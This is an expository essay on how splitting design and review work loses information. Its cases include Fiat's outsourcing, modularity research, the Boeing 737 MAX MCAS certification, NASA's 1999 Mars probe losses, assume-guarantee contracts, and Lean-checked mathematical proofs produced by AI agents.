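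Fiat's project engineers had only a vague idea of how to design many of the components they were supposed to integrate, so they gave suppliers unclear and incomplete specifications. This often led to expensive redesign, which Fiat had to negotiate with the suppliers, coordinate and pay for. Fiat's director of vehicle concept and integration concluded in 2006 that "you cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about". An engineer at one supplier agreed that customers who had never designed a complex component could not really control the work of those designing it.

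Fiat fixed most of the performance problems before its cars went on sale. The damage was mainly late launches and development costs so high that the models struggled to break even. Work on the complete car therefore caught much of what the specifications had missed, but by then changes were expensive.

Fiat's research centres still employed engineers who understood the components in depth, yet the problem persisted. On individual projects, suppliers' engineers had taken over the design work, and Fiat's own staff mostly managed the process. An organization can apparently have the expertise it needs and still write poor specifications if its experts are not involved in writing them.

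By the time Fiat's managers understood this, they lacked the money and time to bring all the design work back. They chose one model in each market segment as a template, and Fiat took responsibility for designing that model's key systems and integrating them into the car. Its engineers or outside firms could then reuse those designs in related models. Development time for some projects fell from 26 months to 18 or even 15. Becker and Zirpoli credit the template process, but they also call virtual simulation a key enabling factor, so better knowledge of components may explain only part of the improvement.

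### Knowing more than the firm makes

Aircraft engine makers also buy in components, but they have kept more of the knowledge. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied the history of engine control systems to ask why firms know about more than they make. They found that such firms need the extra knowledge because the technologies in a product advance at different speeds and its parts can affect one another in ways nobody predicted. If electronics improves faster than the machinery it controls, for instance, someone has to work out whether the old division between them still makes sense, and neither supplier is well placed to do so.

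Prencipe (2000) found that engine makers had deepened their knowledge of both component technologies and the control system's overall architecture. He argues that to specify, assess, test and integrate a bought-in component, they need to understand how it works inside. Fiat had acted as if it could give up its knowledge of the components and keep its knowledge of the architecture. According to Zirpoli and Becker, Toyota avoided this mistake. Many firms copied its methods of coordinating suppliers, but Toyota also made sure that it never depended on suppliers for key component knowledge. This required heavy investment in its own research and development, which reduces the savings from outsourcing.

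These findings show a limit of Parnas's information hiding. Whoever writes an interface, or decides whether it is still right, needs to know something about the inside of the modules it connects. So does a reviewer who must decide whether a supplier's test covers the conditions the part will meet in the finished product.

### Splitting too finely or too coarsely

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, used a simulation to examine the risks of dividing work too finely or too coarsely. The simulation represents a product as a set of design choices and fixes in advance which choices affect one another. The simulated designers cannot see this true structure, so they work with their own division into modules, which may be finer or coarser. All the teams work at the same time, each trying small changes to its own module and keeping those that improve that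 module's performance. Designers can also replace a whole module with one from another design. The researchers then compared how products developed under different divisions.

When work is divided too finely, teams can keep adjusting to each other without ever producing parts that match. In an invented example, a fan needs either a large motor with a thick housing or a small motor with a thin one, and separate teams design the motor and the housing. They start with a large motor and a thin housing. The motor team switches to a small motor to fit the thin housing, while the housing team switches to a thick housing to fit the large motor. The parts still don't match, so both teams switch back, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. After every round, each team can truthfully report that it has adapted to the other's latest design. A single team responsible for both parts would change only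 one of them.

A division that is too coarse wastes good work. Suppose two designs each have two parts that really are independent. The parts score 8 and 3 in the first design, and 4 and 9 in the second. A firm that treats each design as indivisible will choose the second, for a total of 13 rather than 11. If it knew where to divide them, it could combine the 8 with the 9 and get 17.

In Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, too fine a division destabilized the design, while too much integration led to little search and an early commitment to inferior designs. Too fine a division was the more serious error, because teams could keep changing the design without improving the product at all. A firm that is unsure where the true boundaries lie therefore has some reason to prefer larger modules. That conclusion applies to teams that are still changing a design. A reviewer judging a finished product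 does not run the same risk, but can still miss a fault that crosses a boundary.

### What stable design rules make possible

The total of 17 is a small example of the gains that Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, who also co-wrote the aligner study, described in *Design Rules* (2000). Design rules are the decisions that every team must accept. In Becker and Zirpoli's summary, they cover the product's architecture, its interfaces, the protocols for integrating its modules and the standards for testing them. Within those rules, each team can develop and test its module without consulting the others. MacDuffie (2013) describes the expected result as faster, less constrained innovation, with specialized suppliers free to concentrate on their own components.

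Baldwin and Clark treat each new version of a module as an option, which the firm can take up if it is better than the old version and ignore if it is worse. Suppose that redesigning a whole product changes its value by a normally distributed random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. If the firm keeps the new version only when it is better, the expected gain is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Now suppose that the product consists of M independent modules, which contribute equally to the variation. Each module's value then varies with a standard deviation of σ/√M. If the firm decides on each module separately, the expected gain is

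M × 0.4σ/√M = 0.4σ√M.

With 25 modules, the gain is five times as large, because the firm can keep a good module even when others are bad. If the teams also make ten versions of every module and the firm keeps the best of each, the expected gain rises to about 7.7σ, compared with 1.5σ for ten versions of an undivided product.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the experiments and of writing the rules, and it depends on strong assumptions. The values of the modules must add up, so that improving one never makes another worse. Testing a module on its own must also show what it will be worth in the finished product. That was roughly true of the gap mechanism in a contact aligner, but in a proximity aligner the mechanism's accuracy depended on the components around it.

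The people who write the rules therefore have to know the important dependencies beforehand, and those dependencies have to stay the same long enough to make the rules worth writing. Someone also has to watch for when the dependencies change. Module tests are unlikely to reveal a change, because the teams base those tests on the existing rules. Engineers who know the components well are more likely to notice, which is a reason to keep some of these engineers even when the rules are working.

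Cars have rarely met these conditions. Zirpoli and Camuffo (2009) report that some American and European carmakers tried to make their designs modular but rarely succeeded. In more recent slides, MacDuffie finds that battery-electric cars have less modular designs and more vertically integrated supply chains than combustion-engine cars. Tesla has promised an "unboxed" method of assembly, which MacDuffie classes as modular production but not modular design. Workers could build sections of the car separately, but engineers would still have to design those sections together.

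## The Boeing 737 MAX: a flight control function certified in fragments

Aviation authorities have to watch for changed dependencies when a manufacturer updates an approved aircraft. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer must show that the changed areas of the design, and the areas affected by the change, comply with the regulations. It does not have to reassess the rest. The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft dating from 1967.

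Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient 737 to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. At a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, the engines tended to push the nose up further. If the angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a large movable surface on the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

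### What MCAS did

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the version of MCAS that Boeing originally delivered. MCAS could move the tail when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed an angle of attack above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the tail again five seconds later. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings.

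Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. In March 2016 it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft had behaved unacceptably near a stall. A control surface has less effect in slower air, so MCAS now had to move the stabilizer further. The Seattle Times reported that the limit for one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and that the low-speed version no longer needed a second kind of sensor, an accelerometer, to confirm the manoeuvre. Data from the two accident flights are consistent with the higher limit. The first automatic movements lasted ten and nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second, which is roughly 2.5 degrees each.

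Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died. On both flights the left sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The left sensor read about 20 degrees above the right on the first flight and 59 degrees above on the second.

A different Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the first crash. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening, and the crew switched off the electrical power to the stabilizer. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings, but not the stabilizer's movements or how the crew had stopped them. An overseer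 can lose a fact when a task is split, when results are reported or when they are recombined, and in this case the loss occurred in the reporting.

### What the regulator received

The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. Their findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

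Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work. The FAA, like most aviation authorities, can authorize a manufacturer's employees to approve documents on its behalf. It first delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The panel did not object to delegation, provided that the regulator stays adequately involved.

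MCAS fell under two certification plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the autopilot and flight control computer. The two reviews and the House committee's investigation let readers follow the main documents.

| Document | What it held about MCAS | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | The original high-speed function | Boeing did not update them for low speeds |
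| Stabilizer safety assessment | The hazards of unintended activation | The FAA kept approval at first, then delegated it to Boeing in December 2016 |
| Autoflight safety analysis | The function within the flight control computer | The FAA rejected a revision in January 2017 and delegated approval of the corrected one |
| Summary of the hazard assessment | Hazard ratings, without the detailed analysis | It reached the FAA too late to influence the design |
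| Coordination sheets | Requirements, assumptions and simulator results | Boeing kept them internal |
| Analysis of combined failures | Sensor failures, but not their effect through MCAS | Boeing neither updated it for MCAS nor submitted it |
| Flight crew manual | A description, in the draft | Boeing removed it in early 2016 with the FAA's agreement |

Boeing wrote many of these documents as revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The panel concluded that the documents Boeing submitted would not have made the FAA's technical staff aware of the function's architecture, inputs or limits. Some staff may have learned more in briefings, but the panel could not see what the briefings covered.

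The safety assessment also described an older design. Boeing had based it on Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment. It told the NTSB that pilots had tried the low-speed version in a simulator and that the hazard rating had not changed, but the panel found no documented safety analysis after Revision C. Both accounts can be true, since the simulator session may have reassured the engineers who attended without producing a document that other reviewers could examine.

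The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they did not. The loss occurred at recombination, because the agency had the information but did not use it in the decisions that depended on it. The panel similarly found that information about MCAS had gone to "disconnected groups".

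The decision about the crew manual shows how quickly two groups could come to understand the same function differently. At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, Boeing's senior managers for the MAX approved the low-speed redesign of MCAS. At 11:16 the company's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual and the training material. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The House Transportation Committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it. Either way, the request did not mention the redesign, so this is another case of information lost at the report.

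The FAA uses documents called issue papers to settle unusual certification questions. The MAX had 88, none specifically about MCAS. The panel believed fully informed staff would probably have required one, because MCAS used the stabilizer in a new way, to change how heavy the control column felt. It also thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the smaller tail surface that pilots move with the column. The experts made these judgements after the crashes, so they are weaker evidence than the record of what the FAA received.

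### Where the question about the sensor stopped

Boeing employees raised the single-sensor problem more than once. In December 2015 an authorized representative, who approved work on the FAA's behalf, asked by email whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS or whether something checked the reading. In June 2016 an adviser asked what would happen if the reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

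The next day an engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activations, which had given a test pilot trouble, were a safety or certification issue. A colleague did not think they were a safety issue, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS could eventually find the aircraft badly out of trim, with the stabilizer's setting continuing to force the nose up or down.

The House committee found that Boeing did not investigate these concerns thoroughly enough and did not pass them on to the FAA. No regulation specifically required Boeing to report them. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. The information was in engineers' emails but was not reported to either the manager or the regulator.

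The rules divided the work in a way that made anyone else less likely to find the problem. The review covered the change and the areas it affected, which left out the sensors because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. In a dependency matrix like the one for the PW4098 engine, the row for MCAS would have a mark under the sensor. The Changed Product Rule directs reviewers to check the MCAS column, which shows the parts that depend on MCAS, but not its row, which shows the parts MCAS depends on. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change". The connection that mattered was lost at the split, since an inspector could have followed the existing rule carefully and still left it out.

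Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered the sensors, but only in what its engineers considered the worst case, with one sensor lost and the other giving false readings. They had already rated this case catastrophic, so they did not revisit the analysis when Boeing added MCAS. But MCAS had made the failure of a single sensor far more dangerous, and a single failure is much more likely than a double one. If each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, for example, both would fail on only one flight in ten billion. Here again the information was lost in reporting, because an analysis that gives only the worst severity would produce the same result for the aircraft with and without MCAS, although the two should be judged differently.

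### Four seconds to respond

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with an unintended activation of MCAS. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to react, and manufacturers seem to have treated those four seconds as a design assumption. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily.

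The panel found no studies to support the FAA's figures. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it, unlike a crew on an ordinary flight.

To test the assumption, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would have. The NTSB found that these tests did not simulate the sensor failure that caused the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The simulator pilots faced none of these warnings. Boeing rated unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

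The loss happened when the task was split. Boeing tested how pilots responded to the tail movement, but for their response to a false sensor reading, it relied on assumptions from earlier aircraft, which did not have MCAS. Nobody tested the two together. Repeating the simulator test with more pilots would have given a better estimate of how they react to a moving tail in a quiet cockpit, but the accident crews also had to deal with a false sensor reading.

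Boeing relied on the same assumption when it decided that several unintended activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. But if MCAS moves the stabilizer 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot reverses only 2 degrees, the aircraft is 2 degrees out of trim after four activations, even though the pilot responded to every one. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 movements, then did not fully counter the last few.

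In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", which should have prompted questions. Boeing's coordination sheets mentioned this result from 2015 on, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds, but the company never gave it to the FAA and was not required to. Although one slow response can't show how often airline pilots would be slow, it does show that the hazard rating depended heavily on reaction time. The FAA could not have learned this from the word "major", so the information was lost at the reporting step.

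### How much fragmentation explains

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, put much of the blame on commercial pressure and concealment. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. At a 2013 meeting, employees worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS externally as an addition to speed trim, an existing function. An authorized representative agreed to this plan.

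Boeing's description of MCAS was technically accurate, but it led the FAA to examine the system less closely. The inspector general found, in a passage the committee quotes, that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not make it an area of emphasis.

Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that some of Boeing's communications had done this, and said it was difficult to know whether removing MCAS from the manuals was deceptive or poor judgement. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical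 pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

Others blame the FAA's weak expertise. According to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019), the international panel found that Boeing withheld key information and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. The panel noted that the FAA office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience. More experienced reviewers might have noticed that important details were missing and asked for them, but they could not have found those details in the documents they had.

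Fragmentation is enough to explain the incomplete simulator test and the different pictures that FAA groups had of MCAS. It doesn't explain why employees planned to play down the new function, or why questions about the sensor got poor answers inside Boeing, where engineers had access to the whole design. A good local check, without a view of the whole aircraft, could also have caught two problems that the panel found. MCAS lacked ordinary protections, such as a comparison between sensors, and Boeing had departed from its own process by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard through design.

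The months between the crashes suggest that connecting the sensor to MCAS was not enough while the assumption about how pilots would respond remained in place. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA knew that a false sensor reading could make the tail repeatedly push the nose down. On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and leave the stabilizer's power switched off. The aircraft kept flying, and its safety still depended on pilots recognizing the fault among several alerts. The Ethiopian crew apparently did switch off the power, but by then the aircraft was out of trim, and the power appears from the data to have been on again before the final dive.

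Fragmentation therefore explains much of what the FAA missed before certification, less of what went wrong inside Boeing, and little of the decision to keep the aircraft flying after the first crash.

### What changed

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and always lets pilots overcome it with the control column.

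The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its crew, and reject descriptions of a function that are scattered across several documents. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger before assuming that pilots will respond correctly.

Congress wrote similar requirements into law. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) described a House bill in September, and Congress passed the final law, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, in December. Even where the FAA has delegated the work, a manufacturer must now disclose the design, purpose and failure modes of any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and must submit the system's safety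 assessment.

For significant changes to existing airliners, the law directed the FAA to require assessments that consider effects on the whole aircraft and realistic pilot reaction times. Manufacturers would have to update an assessment after each further significant change and give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind it. Under such rules, Boeing would have had to reassess MCAS after the low-speed redesign and hand over assumptions that stayed in its coordination sheets. The rules do less to prevent information from being lost when the parts are recombined, because the FAA can still receive a complete assessment and fail to show it to the people who decide on pilot training.

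Progress has been uneven. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, drawing on recommendations an advisory committee had made more than twenty years earlier. That February, an expert panel required by the 2020 law had found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit to reduce interference with the people who act for the FAA, but the panel thought that managers could still retaliate against them. An employee who fears retaliation is less likely to pass on a question like the one about the sensor, even if the rules require disclosure.

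Several years without a similar accident would be weak evidence that the new rules work, because fatal airliner crashes were already rare before the panel reported in 2019, averaging one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide. The FAA could learn more by checking whether assessments of modified aircraft include the unchanged parts that a new function relies on, and whether simulator tests reproduce all the alerts that a failure would set off.

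## Two lost Mars probes and machine-checked proofs: contracts between parts

The law that Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes requires manufacturers to give the regulator their safety assumptions in writing. But a written assumption helps only if someone checks that the other parts satisfy it. NASA lost two Mars probes ten weeks apart in 1999, and both times engineers had written a requirement that could have saved the mission. On Mars Climate Orbiter, one team broke a clear requirement and nobody noticed. On Mars Polar Lander, the requirement was probably too vague about the danger it was meant to prevent.

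Both requirements were attempts at an interface contract, a written statement of what a part may assume about the other parts and what it guarantees in return.

### A specification that nobody enforced

Lockheed Martin built and operated Mars Climate Orbiter, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) worked out its path. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in the wheels. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course, so a program on the ground calculated the strength of the push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

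The interface specification required newton-seconds, but according to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program wrote pound-seconds, and the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

A reviewer could have found this error by checking the ground program against the specification, without seeing the navigation software. But NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) explains that neither the programmers nor the testers used the specification properly. Investigators also found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test.

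Format errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation were easier to notice, and they kept the navigators from using the file for the first four months of the flight. The navigators relied instead on emails telling them when the thrusters had fired. Fixing the format did not expose the unit error, because a number in the wrong unit still looks valid. Within a week of starting to use the corrected files in April 1999, the navigators saw that something was wrong with the modelled pushes, but they did not find the cause before the spacecraft reached Mars in September.

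Other people knew several facts that would have helped the navigators. The spacecraft made the same calculation on board, in the correct units, and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the solar array stuck out on one side and sunlight kept turning the spacecraft. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft daily to cancel this effect, then dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The navigators reported their own concerns informally and by email instead of using the formal procedure for anomalies.

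The Mars Climate Orbiter team had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars. After the loss, they recalculated the path with the right units and got 57 km, well below the 80 km minimum the spacecraft could survive. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, director Edward Stone blamed the loss on an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The investigation board described a wider problem in its later report. According to Spaceflight Now, its members had repeatedly found themselves asking "Who's in charge?"

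### A touchdown signal high above the ground

Mars Polar Lander went silent as it arrived on 3 December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, and a touchdown signal made the software shut down the descent engines. The legs unfolded while the lander still hung from its parachute, more than a kilometre up, and the movement could briefly trigger a sensor. The software could store that false signal and act on it once it began using touchdown data near the ground. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reports that the engines probably shut down at about 130 feet (40 metres), and that the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 mph, roughly nine times the planned landing speed.

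JPL's review board found compelling evidence for this explanation but had no flight data to confirm it, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The board could not rule out other causes, such as micrometeoroid damage to the heat shield or a landing site that the probe could not survive.

Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false touchdown signals, and they had required the software to ignore them. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the requirement did not describe these signals specifically, so the software designers did not properly account for them. A programmer who read only that the software should not use touchdown data too early could reasonably have written code that waited before shutting down the engines but kept the signals it had already stored.

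### Reliable parts and an unsafe whole

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses the Polar Lander in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) to argue that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it consistently meets its requirements. Safety depends on how the parts behave together in a particular setting. An inspector can establish that a valve is reliable by testing it, but can't tell from the valve alone whether the chemical plant around it is safe.

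In Leveson's account, no part of the lander failed. The sensors responded to movement in the legs, and the software responded to the sensors by shutting down the engines. The designers had not considered all the ways leg deployment could affect engine control. A more reliable computer would have carried out the same shutdown.

Leveson adds that a system can be safe even if its parts are unreliable. A railway signal that turns red whenever it breaks may delay many trains without endangering any of them. Her recommended method therefore starts with the accidents the whole system must avoid, such as engines stopping in mid-air, and works out what each part must do to prevent them.

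The lander's software arguably did fail, since its designers were supposed to make it ignore early signals. Whether it counts as a failed part depends on whether we judge it by what the engineers intended or by what they wrote down. Climate Orbiter is a weaker example for Leveson's argument, because its ground program violated a written requirement and an ordinary check of that one program could have caught the error. Her argument matters most when the requirements are incomplete, as they were for some of the loads in the PW4098 engine.

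### Contracts that a machine can check

Computer scientists have developed a way to combine local checks without losing the connections between parts. They call it assume-guarantee reasoning, and its simplest rule has three lines:

1. Whenever assumption A holds, part M guarantees property P.
2. Part N guarantees A, whatever M does.
3. Therefore M and N together guarantee P.

Suppose a 600 kg spacecraft will fire its thrusters 500 times on the way to Mars. The thruster team guarantees that every push it reports is within 0.6 newton-seconds of the true value. The navigation team assumes this and guarantees that its estimate of the total change in velocity will be within 0.5 metres per second of the true value. Each reported push adds at most 0.6/600 = 0.001 metres per second of error to the estimate, so 500 pushes add at most 0.5. If the rest of its calculation is exact, the navigation team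 can prove its guarantee without seeing the thruster team's code.

A reviewer can now check the thruster program alone. If it reports pound-seconds, a push of 6 newton-seconds appears as 1.35. That is 4.65 too low, so the program fails the check.

One side's guarantee also has to be at least as strong as the other side's assumption. If the thruster team guaranteed accuracy only to within 1 newton-second, both programs could satisfy their own contracts while the velocity estimate was wrong by 0.83 metres per second. To catch this, someone has to compare the two contracts but does not need to read either program.

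A computer can do some of this checking. Some programming languages let programmers attach units to numbers, and their compilers reject a program that passes pound-seconds where the contract requires newton-seconds. However, if a programmer copies a figure in pounds from a manufacturer's data sheet and labels it as newtons, the compiler will accept it. Somebody still has to check that the labels are correct for the real thruster.

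### When each guarantee depends on the other

In the simplest rule, N's guarantee does not depend on M. But many real parts depend on each other, which makes it tempting to use each part's guarantee to justify the other's.

Suppose two programs each control a light. Program A turns on its light after B's comes on, and program B turns on its light after A's comes on. Both satisfy the contract "if the other light comes on, mine will too". Someone who combined these contracts carelessly might conclude that both lights will come on, but they can stay off forever. A manager makes the same mistake if two reviewers each approve one part on condition that the other part is sound, and the manager counts this as two approvals.

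Circular assumptions can still be sound if the contracts rule out something bad and each guarantee covers one more step than its assumption. Suppose two programs repeatedly exchange numbers, and each guarantees that its next number will be in range if all the numbers it has received so far were in range. Then neither program ever sends a number that is out of range. A program that sent the first such number would have received only numbers in range until then, so it would have broken its contract.

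The extra step is necessary because if each program guaranteed only to stay in range for as long as the other did, both could go out of range at the same moment without breaking their contracts. The argument also doesn't work for the lights. They only have to come on eventually, so there is no first moment at which one has failed to do so.

### Secure components in an insecure system

A system can lack some properties even when every part has them unconditionally. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Daryl McCullough studied systems that are secure in the sense that people who see only the public output can learn nothing about the secret input. He showed that connecting two components that are each secure in this sense can produce a system that is not.

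In a slightly simplified version of his example, two components, A and B, send each other confidential messages. Each chooses at random how many to send. A also receives secret messages from outside. When A gives a signal, both stop counting, and each publishes whether its count of messages sent and received is odd or even.

| Secret messages from outside | Sent by A to B | Sent by B to A | A publishes | B publishes |
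|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | odd | odd |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | even | even |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | even | odd |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | odd | even |

A's result alone reveals nothing about the secret messages, because the random number of messages A sent could explain either answer. The same is true of B's result. But the two counts differ by the number of secret messages from outside, so the results match if that number is even and differ if it is odd. As with the two teams that might use different units, the information is available only to someone who sees both sides.

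Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave a general account of such properties in *Hyperproperties* (2008). Many safety requirements apply to each run of a system separately. For example, the lander violates its requirement if the engines shut down above the ground in a single run. Secrecy, however, depends on what else could have happened. An observer learns nothing about the secret only if the system could have produced the same public output with a different secret. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty. A limit on average response time is another example, since no single run shows whether the average is acceptable.

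This helps explain why connecting parts can destroy secrecy. A connection rules out some of the runs each part could have had on its own. A part that does nothing harmful in any of its runs will do nothing harmful in those that remain, but its secrecy may have depended on the runs that were ruled out. For example, connecting A and B makes it impossible for A to publish "odd" and B to publish "even" unless a secret message has arrived, which they could do before.

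McCullough also proposed a stricter requirement, restrictiveness, that still holds when components are connected. Reviewers can then go back to checking one component at a time, but like the 33 kg limit on each part of a 100 kg product, the requirement can rule out acceptable combinations.

### Why a lemma's statement is enough

Mathematical proofs are much easier to divide safely. A lemma is an intermediate result in a larger proof. Its statement works as a contract, with the hypotheses as assumptions and the conclusion as the guarantee. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, including whether each use of a lemma satisfies its hypotheses.

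A later proof can use only what the lemma states, not how someone proved it, so replacing the lemma's proof with another valid one makes no difference to the final theorem. To establish that the theorem follows, the rest of the proof therefore needs only each lemma's statement and confirmation that Lean accepted its proof. Polar Lander's sensors, by contrast, could affect the engines through behaviour that the software designers' requirement did not describe. Lean also blocks the kind of circular argument that fails for the two lights, because a proof cannot simply assume its own conclusion.

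This makes it possible to divide a very large proof among AI agents. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days on the way to the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

The company Axiom Math went further in October 2026 by formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents started from a blueprint that is available on the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues). A Chinese news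 report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says the team divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

The project also tested how well human mathematicians had divided the same proof. Most of the errors it found were minor, such as misprints and missing hypotheses, but 34 deviations from the published record were serious enough to need resolving. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网, a 1986 proof of the theorem relied on a claim that is false for one particular group, and the team repaired the argument with a new theorem. Other mathematicians could rely on the published result for decades without noticing the problem. In Lean, nobody can complete a proof that depends on a false claim unless they add the claim as an assumption, so the agents found the error when they tried to reproduce the argument.

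Definitions caused trouble too. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by researchers at Tsinghua University that had formalized four major theorems from the classification by August 2026. Its source papers came from different decades and differed in notation, definitions and unstated conditions, and the system had to resolve a conflict between the definitions in two classic works. The proof network for one of its theorems contains 30,298 declarations and 186,187 dependencies. FormaTheoria's agents work on independent tasks in parallel, but the system makes changes one at a time when they could affect the whole network. It stops and refers doubtful cases to a person.

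### What a person still has to read

Reading Axiom's 43.1 million lines at one line per second, without a break, would take more than 16 months. Nobody has to do that to trust the theorem. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it. But the checker can't determine whether the theorem means what people think it means.

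A reader therefore has to check the final statement and every definition it depends on. Suppose somebody accidentally defined a simple group so that the order of combining its elements never mattered. Every such finite group is cyclic of prime order, so the classification would have a short, valid proof. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would leave out nearly everything that makes the classification difficult.

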